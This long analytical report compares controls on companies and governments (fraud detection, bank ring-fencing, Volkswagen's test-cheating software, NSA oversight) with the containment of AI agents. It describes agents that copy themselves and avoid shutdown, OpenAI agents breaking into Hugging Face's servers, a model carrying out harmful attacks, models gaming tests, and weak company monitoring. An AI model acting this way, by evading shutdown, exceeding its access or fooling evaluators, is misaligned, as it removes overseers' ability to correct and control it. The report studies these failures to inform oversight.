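Reid and colleagues point out that no common body issues identities to self-hosted agents, so it may be unclear who is responsible for one. They also consider an agent that copies itself, obtains its own computing power and avoids shutdown. On the open internet, no party could force all the copies to shut down. They suggest that organisations cap the resources an agent can use and choose models that are not capable enough to do these things, but both precautions have to be in place before the agent starts copying itself.

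Releasing a model's weights has one advantage for independence, because nobody can then change every copy at once. A bad update can't disable them all unless every owner installs it. But each copy keeps its original flaws until its owner replaces it, and some owners never will. A developer or government that wants to be able to stop a model everywhere therefore has to decide that before anyone releases the weights.

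## The record of controlling companies and governments

Courts, police and regulators would be responsible for recalling a released model, so it matters how well they control the organisations they already watch. Grace and Hanson both assume that people keep companies more or less under control. Researchers have measured part of that record for large American companies, but the evidence for governments is mostly individual cases.

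### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

The number of known frauds is a poor measure of how much fraud occurs, because a country that catches very few will look honest. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated undetected fraud by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies until late 2001. An accounting scandal at one client, Enron, then ruined Andersen's reputation. Its other clients had to find new auditors, while journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) searched those companies for similar frauds.

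The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If both hold, the rate of fraud found at the former clients is the true rate, and the rate found at other companies is the part that normal scrutiny catches. For instance, if fraud came to light at 6 per cent of the former clients and 2 per cent of other companies, normal scrutiny would be catching one fraud in three.

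Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Securities fraud here means misleading investors about something that matters to them. The SEC is the American regulator of share trading.

| Type of misconduct | Cases found | Estimated share that normal scrutiny detects |
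|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts later corrected for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| All alleged securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases that the SEC pursued | 59 | 52% |

They trust the first two rows most, because new auditors were well placed to find that sort of misconduct and less likely to find other sorts, such as a price-fixing deal. Together those rows give a detection rate of one third, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent.

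In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by one third, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, gives a total of about 10 per cent, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent. The same calculation suggests that 41 per cent were misreporting their accounts in some way, though many of those errors may have been minor. The frauds in both of this team's studies are described as alleged because companies almost always settle such cases without admitting guilt.

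Dyck and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure a lower bound because the extra scrutiny may have missed some frauds. It is a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than average. If they were more dishonest, normal scrutiny catches more than a third of frauds, and fraud is rarer than the estimate suggests. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this in eight measures from the years before the scandal. Discovery rates in the two groups were also similar again by 2004 to 2006. Other methods mostly give the same figure or a higher one. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which 169 finance chiefs thought that 18 per cent of companies manipulated earnings to misrepresent their performance.

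The estimate is also old. Congress tightened auditing in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and Dyck and colleagues can't tell how much that helped.

### Who exposes it

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first brought each of 216 alleged frauds to light. They read roughly 800 news reports per case. In about 30 per cent of cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. They attributed the other 152 cases to outsiders or individual employees.

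Employees exposed 17 per cent of the 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers exposed about 14 per cent, and journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent, although finding such cases is a large part of what the public expects of them. Employees and industry regulators have an advantage because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, whereas the SEC has to search for it.

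Most people who exposed fraud had little to gain. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 per cent of those who had audited a fraudulent company and exposed nothing. Employees fared worse. In 45 per cent of the cases employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous, and 82 per cent of those who gave their names said they had been sacked, pushed out or given different duties.

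Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under an American law on fraud against the government, an informant can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. One study found that successful claimants collected $46.7 million on average. It also found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

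These percentages leave out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that a board noticed early and ended quietly, so internal controls may work much better than the study suggests. The whistleblowers are a biased sample too, because they decided that speaking up was worth it. Their colleagues who stayed silent may have had more to lose.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how often employees expose fraud at their own company. Employees exposed about 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12 per cent. If known frauds are a third of the total, employees exposed about 4 per cent of all frauds. Human conscience is a safeguard, but in large companies it has usually not been enough to expose a fraud.

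### What deters companies

The central estimate is that about 90 per cent of large companies are not committing securities fraud in a given year. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the law. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on four kinds of measure: the laws themselves, punishments such as fines and prosecutions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. It found too few studies of gentler measures, such as warning letters, to draw conclusions about them.

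They calculated 25 average effects, with separate averages for studies of individuals, companies and whole regions. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Among companies, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.08 and could easily be due to chance. For combined measures it was 0.11, which was significant but accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in offending.

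The results for regulation conflict, and neither is a good basis for policy. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found, on average, a large deterrent effect. Eighteen studies that measured correlations found slightly more offending under stricter regulation, though the difference could have been due to chance. The review's summary describes the company-level effects of regulation as not significant, which fits only the second result.

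*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), by most of the team behind the 2014 review, analysed 80 effects from 58 studies. Regulation was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, but its effect was inconsistent, while combinations of measures deterred them consistently. The criminologist John Braithwaite, whose definition of corporate crime the 2014 review had used, praised the work in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but noted that most of its tests had limits.

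These weak results don't prove that punishment is useless. Inspectors tend to visit companies they already suspect, and they record more violations the more they look, which makes enforcement seem ineffective in official data. Poor research design biases results in the other direction, since Simpson and colleagues found that less rigorous studies reported stronger deterrence. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the averages.

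Low fines are another, simpler reason to expect weak deterrence. If the chance of detection is one in three, Becker's formula requires a penalty of more than three times the gain to deter an offence. Simpson and colleagues cite research showing that corporate fines are often smaller than the harm done.

### Barriers inside companies

Some measures work more like containment, because they limit what one part of an organisation can do, regardless of what its managers want. The mildest is an information barrier. For example, an investment bank may be advising on a secret takeover while its own traders deal in the target's shares. The bank therefore puts the advisers on a separate floor, locks their files, has compliance staff supervise contact with the traders, and keeps a list of shares that nobody may trade.

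Separated departments still have the same employer, and often the same interest in its profits. In 2003 ten Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle allegations that their investment bankers had influenced research meant to give investors impartial advice. Research analysts had an incentive to please the bankers because banking fees helped fund the analysts' pay. The settlement required separate budgets for research and banking, and a chaperone for many conversations between analysts and bankers.

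Courts distrust information barriers that a firm improvises. In 1998 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, stopped the accountants KPMG from investigating the affairs of a former client, Prince Jefri of Brunei, for another client. KPMG had set up a barrier for the job within a single department, whose staff were used to working together. The judges were not satisfied that it would keep his information confidential. Nobody can say how often such barriers leak, because staff can talk to each other without leaving a record.

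Forced separation removes the common owner as well. In 1984 the American telephone company AT&T settled a case the government had brought ten years earlier by giving up its local networks, which became seven independent companies. But mergers can undo a separation if regulators allow them. By the end of 2006, four of the seven had merged into one company, which had also bought AT&T and taken its name.

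### The ring-fence around British banks

Britain chose something between the two after the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2019 its largest retail banks have had to keep ordinary deposits and overdrafts in a separate company with its own board and capital. This ring-fenced bank may not trade investments on its own account, faces tight limits on lending to other financial firms, and must deal with the rest of its group as it would with an unrelated company. This is meant to let customers still reach their money if the group's investment bank collapses. The rules cover Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

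Parliament required an outside evaluation, which was chaired by the former fund manager Keith Skeoch. The Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022) concluded that retail banking was safer than before the crisis and that ring-fencing had contributed. It found no evidence that banks were "tunnelling under" the fence, and judged that they had been cautious in applying the rules. This is a better result than for most controls on companies. However, the rules had been in force for only three years and no group covered by them had failed, so ring-fencing had not yet been tested in the situation it was designed for.

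The panel doubted that the ring-fence could do all of that job. Officials now regard some investment banking as critical to the economy, and the rules put that work outside the ring-fence, so in a crisis the government could not simply save the retail bank and let the rest go bankrupt. It would need its separate powers for winding down or restructuring a failing bank. The ring-fence had also concentrated the retail banks' lending in British mortgages, while the parts outside had become less able to withstand a sudden loss of funding.

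The banks put the cost at about £2.9 billion to set up and £1.5 billion a year to run. These are rough figures. £1 billion of the annual cost is for items such as lost business, which the banks valued themselves. The Treasury had forecast an annual cost of between £1.8 billion and £3.9 billion.

The rules also burdened some customers. They were meant to keep retail banks away from risky financial firms, but their definition included small mortgage brokers and financial advisers. One small firm told the panel that it had been left without even a basic savings account.

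Other countries separated banks' trading instead. France made banks put large trading operations into separate subsidiaries, all of which have since closed. Germany permits separate subsidiaries for pure speculation, but no bank has set one up. Banks in Britain have also nearly stopped this type of speculation, which they attribute partly to higher capital requirements and personal liability for managers. Much of it has moved to hedge funds and specialist traders that face fewer bank rules. Separation moved some of the risk to these firms, and the panel advised regulators to keep watching the banks' loans to them.

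Pressure to loosen the ring-fencing rules has been constant. In March 2023 HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the failing British arm of Silicon Valley Bank for £1, and the government exempted the deal from some of the rules so that HSBC could fund it. In 2025 the threshold for ring-fencing rose from £25 billion of deposits to £35 billion. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) proposed giving ring-fenced banks an allowance for activities that the rules otherwise forbid, worth up to 10 per cent of a standard measure of their lending risk. Under the proposals, the regulator would also consult on letting the two sides of a bank share staff and systems. HM Treasury (2026) took responses on the details until September.

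The pressure exists partly because retail deposits are cheap. Between 2010 and 2019 they cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than borrowing in financial markets. Some banks asked to lend that money more freely to their own investment banks. HM Treasury refused because this would make the two sides financially dependent on each other, which the fence is meant to prevent. Some of the banks had also warned against it.

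The ring-fence has probably lasted because somebody other than the bank controls it. A bank that wants to be rid of its ring-fence cannot simply remove it, the way a programmer can switch off a sandbox. But all five ring-fences depend on one set of rules, so a mistake in loosening those rules would weaken every one.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test. The cars met the legal limits during the test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

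Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the company's deception in 2006. A supervisor told them to carry on and not to get caught, according to the statement of facts that the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The deception continued for another nine years.

Outside researchers found signs of Volkswagen's emissions cheating before regulators did. A non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid researchers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to test a few diesel cars on the road, and published their results in May 2014. When Californian and federal regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that did not work. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen formally confessed in September,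 after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its next models. Meanwhile, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi had destroyed thousands of documents.

The company paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. It also agreed to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars, and paid a €1 billion fine in Germany. The total cost exceeded €30 billion, and much of it fell on shareholders who had known nothing about the wrongdoing.

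Punishment of individuals was slower and less complete. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within a week. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but he stayed in Germany, which did not extradite him. His trial there began in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. American courts sent an engineer to prison for 40 months and a manager for seven years. In May 2025, almost ten years after the confession, a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison.

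The regulators had clear limits and the power to keep the cars off the market, and the threat to use that power finally worked. But they lacked a test that the cars couldn't detect. Evaluators of AI models have the same problem, and the road tests suggest that measuring behaviour in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory would partly solve it.

### Divided powers and divided knowledge

A government can't discipline itself with fines, so constitutions divide its power. In the United States, Congress makes the law and controls the money, the president's administration carries the law out, and the courts decide whether it has done so legally. The arrangement works only if each branch knows roughly what the others are doing.

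Secret services also compartmentalise knowledge, so a person with a security clearance learns a particular secret only if their work requires it. This applies the principle of least privilege to people. It limits what one spy can steal, but also what a judge, legislator or colleague can discover.

The two forms of division conflicted at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government. From 2001 the agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. From 2006 a secret court renewed the agency's permission roughly every 90 days, after hearing only the government's side. Some members of Congress also received briefings, so all three branches were involved in the programme.

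The court depended largely on what the agency told it, and it found abuses late. In early 2009 the agency admitted that it had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard the court had set. It had told the court that they all did. A judge wrote that a critical safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For some months the court required the agency to seek approval for its searches case by case, then relaxed the requirement.

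Legislators who knew about the programme could not discuss it in public. In March 2013 one of them, Senator Ron Wyden, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at an open hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly".

Three months later newspapers published one of the court's orders, which they had obtained from Edward Snowden, a contractor who had copied many of the agency's files. Once the public knew, the official checks began to work. A federal privacy board reported in 2014 that the programme lacked a sound legal basis, and found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it that November.

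Prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. They charged no official over the programme.

Snowden's disclosures were also a failure of containment. As a system administrator, he had access to far more than his work required. American officials estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, though others dispute the figure. Many of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' phone calls, and officials said that publishing some of them had damaged legitimate operations. Insiders like him are an unpredictable check on government, because a foreign spy could have used the same access.

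The NSA responded by requiring two people for some sensitive tasks, and its director said it would cut the number of system administrators by about 90 per cent, largely through automation. Both steps make another theft less likely, but they also leave fewer people able to reveal the next illegal programme. O'Keefe fears the same could happen if obedient AI systems replaced officials.

One famous case isn't enough to estimate how often governments break their own rules. Secret programmes that never leak are missing from the record, and there is no group of former clients from which to estimate how many exist.

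### The time it takes to stop, and the price

Neither Volkswagen nor the NSA stopped quickly after being detected. Volkswagen confessed 16 months after the road test results appeared, and the NSA's phone programme ended 29 months after the first newspaper report. OpenAI began stopping its agents within hours of the last alert.

Some of the delay protects people who may be innocent. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. By the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, almost nothing remained of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people. By contrast, an operator that stops an AI agent by mistake can usually start it again.

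Controls on companies can save more money than they cost even if they prevent only a little misconduct. Using earlier estimates of what a fraud costs, Dyck and colleagues calculate that fraud destroys 1.6 per cent of the value of American public companies each year. That was $254 billion in 2004 and would be $830 billion at 2021 share prices. Complying with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act cost companies about $20 billion a year. If the act reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10 to 9 per cent, it would save shareholders about $25 billion, more than the cost of compliance. Like Becker's model, this calculation applies better to losses spread over thousands of companies than to a single disaster.

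## How far outsiders control the companies that contain AI

An AI company chooses the sandbox for its agents, and it would lose the work that a stricter one ruled out. Its staff read the alerts, and its managers decide whether to tell anyone about a failure. Containment can therefore fail because of what the company does, even if every barrier works as designed.

From May 2025 Anthropic released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic did not run the filters on contractors' chats until April 2026. The problem was that nobody had applied the filters to those chats, not that the filters had overlooked a dangerous request. A sandbox fails in the same way if nobody switches it on, and so does an alarm if staff dismiss it, as OpenAI's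 staff did two weeks before the company's agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

Outsiders know about the filters because Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 Risk Report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, lists other failures the company disclosed, including one in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic did not have to disclose these failures, and doing so can make it look worse than a competitor that keeps quiet. Google, for example, said nothing about its model's three intrusions until a newspaper asked.

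A company can also rewrite its own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a dispute between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos. Those measures are evidence of how Anthropic has behaved so far. But Anthropic could drop its commitment without anyone's permission, which British banks cannot do with their ring-fence when it becomes expensive.

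### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. A model is misaligned if it has aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do. Anthropic claims only that, if they did have such misalignment, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

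Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

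Their agreement is weak evidence that AI is easy to contain. A model that is safe because it cannot yet do much harm will be followed by a more capable one, and the barriers have to be good enough to contain that model by then.

The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto makes any published review less informative, because readers never see the reviews a company blocks.

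METR's reviews have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and at the time it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people or competitors, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and publish reasoned conclusions. It adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

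METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research showed the limits of outside review. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers that evidence was missing, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

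Access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version put the central estimate just below double and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is a weak safeguard when the result is this close and the company alone sets, measures and interprets it.

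### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority the company chooses to give it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would usually have to step aside.

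Gyges wrote in September, before METR called Anthropic's report inadequate. That criticism is some evidence that personal ties have not made METR lenient. But Anthropic can still end METR's access, so METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom the bank cannot dismiss.

Outside evaluators are also seriously short of staff. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents, a first automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for closer reading, which would have been more than 1.5 million each for a team of six. Anthropic used Claude to read them. Outside evaluators will probably have to rely on AI readers too, perhaps including the model under investigation, as the investigators at OpenAI did.

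Ajeya Cotra, one of those investigators, doubts that anyone is ready to audit AI companies. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a capable system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on published tests only because training taught it to do well on them. She wants companies to make the evidence public so that researchers can work out standards. Financial auditors have had standards for decades, yet they exposed only about a tenth of the American frauds that came to light through outsiders or individual employees.

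### Investigating incidents

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to log every serious incident and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants investigators to trace the behaviour back to the training that produced it and judge whether the company's planned remedy would work.

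This requires far more access than reading a company's report. Investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar episodes

METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR proposes narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

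OpenAI granted part of this by letting Wijk and colleagues read transcripts and talk to staff, but the agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. They could study what the agents did but not why OpenAI failed to stop them, the question most relevant to whether outsiders can rely on the company to contain its next model.

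Even preparing for an outside investigation can reveal failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff found the January break-in, which their first search had missed, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

In September, Chris Painter, president of METR, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR can supply such facts only if companies give it access. A legislature could instead give investigators a legal right to demand the facts.

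### Powers that governments used in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

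The withdrawal shows that a government can quickly take a hosted model out of use without finding its users, but not that the government knows which models to stop. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. Amazon's report of a jailbreak had apparently prompted it, and officials had not formally tested the model or agreed on what would make a model too dangerous to release. Because the government was already in dispute with Anthropic, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was acting on safety concerns or punishing a company it disliked.

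Other federal measures are formally voluntary. In June President Trump ordered officials to develop a framework under which companies give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that companies do not have to take part. Lawyers writing for Just Security add that courts would block a compulsory licence unless an existing law or a new one from Congress authorised it.

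Companies may still find it hard to refuse. On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Informal pressure can work faster than legislation, but a company cannot easily appeal against it, and nobody outside can check whether officials treat competitors alike.

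The government's evaluators may not be independent either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Evaluators under political direction could be pressured to approve a favoured company's model or find fault with another's.

American states have relied on more ordinary legal powers. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition of states that demanded more openness from OpenAI. In August the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). According to a KQED headline, the attack slipped past California's AI law.

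When California approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, it obtained a binding agreement from the company. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. The agreement evidently did not prevent the attack, though it may not have been written with unreleased research models in mind. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Even if the state wins, there is only weak evidence that penalties deter companies.

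### Promises to the White House

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. The accord commits them to internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes this as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, adds that they also made a promise about containment, which was to announce by the same deadline how they planned to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the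 companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. AI companies also hire their own auditors, as Enron hired Arthur Andersen. An auditor who reports bad news may therefore lose the client, and without common standards it will be hard to tell a careful audit from a lenient one.

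The measures differ in what a company risks by refusing:

| Measure | Legally binding? | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The June export controls on Anthropic's models | Yes, while in force | It faces penalties under export law |
| Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI | Yes, but only for information | A court can order it to comply |
| OpenAI's restructuring agreement with California | Yes | The state can go to court |
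| California's lawsuit | Not unless a court rules against OpenAI or OpenAI settles | A court decides |
| Government access before release | No | It may face informal pressure |
| The White House accord and its deadlines | No | It may lose favour with the government |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | No law requires them | METR can say so publicly |

The binding measures mostly came after something had gone wrong, while the measures meant to prevent the next failure are mostly voluntary.

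### Treating models as insiders

Microsoft did not sign the accord, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed a way for companies to control AI from within. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports his argument that an advanced model is like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

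The comparison with organisations is useful because they already know how to limit insiders. They can give each one narrow access, keep logs, and require a second person for dangerous steps, as the NSA did after Snowden. These precautions do not depend on knowing whether the insider is honest. But hundreds of AI deployments could think alike and all act within minutes, which a company's insiders rarely do, so a button that stops one model at a time may be too slow. A stop button also helps only if the authorised person presses it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the ExploitGym run in June but decided they did not need to.

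Microsoft has also drafted a code of conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. OpenAI's agents should likewise have accepted failure on their impossible tasks.

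Microsoft had not used the draft code in training when it published the draft in September, so there is no evidence yet that the code changes models' behaviour. Microsoft intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. AISI's simulations give some reason to doubt that the code will work, since Mythos 5 often carried out attacks that it described, when asked, as harmful to real people. A model may be able to recite a rule about shutdown and still break it. Nadella's precautions would limit the damage if that happened, so they are a better basis for containment than the code alone. However, both the code and the precautions are Microsoft's own policies, and Microsoft can change them.

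### A few developers or millions of users

A regulator can watch the six companies that signed the accord much more closely than it can watch millions of users. With 60 inspectors, it could send ten to each company, but if it had to inspect ten million users, each inspector would have about 167,000. Developers can also change what all their users do. When Anthropic made its automatic reviewer the default, the change affected far more programmers than any inspector could visit.

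Large companies can resist outside control more strongly than individual users can. Calvin criticised Anthropic for a draft bill it had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in his view, made it extremely difficult for the federal government to block a company's model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Concentration also makes a regulator's mistakes more harmful, since one bad order can take a model away from every customer.

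Developers cannot take over all of their customers' decisions. A hospital or an insurer still chooses which records its agents can read and which payments they can make. Regulating developers is therefore most useful for faults in a model and for safeguards that the developer runs, and least useful for permissions that each customer sets.

The advantage of having only a few companies to regulate largely disappears once a capable model's weights are public, because people can then run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the regulator has to watch users instead. The regulator can act on the developer before release, but only if it has authority over that developer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework does not cover open models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios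 that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced open models from China.

Control over a few developers can still gain time. If open models took nine months to match a new hosted model's hacking ability, restricting the hosted model would give software companies up to nine months to repair the flaws it could exploit. Strict rules might also shorten that lead. Stratfor warns that limits on American models could slow innovation in the United States and help Chinese competitors. Customers who lose access to a hosted model without warning also have a reason to prefer an open model, which nobody can withdraw.

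## Experiments that put groups of AI agents under organisational rules

An operator can manage a group of AI agents much as an employer manages staff, by dividing up the work, deciding who sees which documents and penalising those who break the rules. Researchers have tried this on small groups of agents, mostly in simulations. The results depended largely on who enforced the rules.

### Agents that make their own rules

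Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, imposed no organisational rules. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. From a full lake the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if it takes more, the stock shrinks, and below five tons it collapses. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

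All five agents in a run used the same model, and the outcome depended heavily on which one. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent, while most of the other models never managed it. Agents that were reminded what would happen if everyone took too much survived four months longer on average, so poor foresight, rather than greed, caused much of the failure. Greed still played a part, as the survival rate of four GPT-4o agents fell to 33 per cent when a selfish newcomer joined them.

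In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave eight newer models the same kind of lake and let them write laws as short programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted and nobody starved in 75 per cent of runs with laws and 52.5 per cent without, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the group succeeded in one run out of 40 with laws and in none without.

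The agents often proposed laws that would have saved the group by expelling a member, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of those whose preview named the member to be expelled. In a controlled test of one such law, 8 per cent of votes were in favour when the preview named the member, compared with 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen later and did not appear in the preview.

### Published rules, fines and a log

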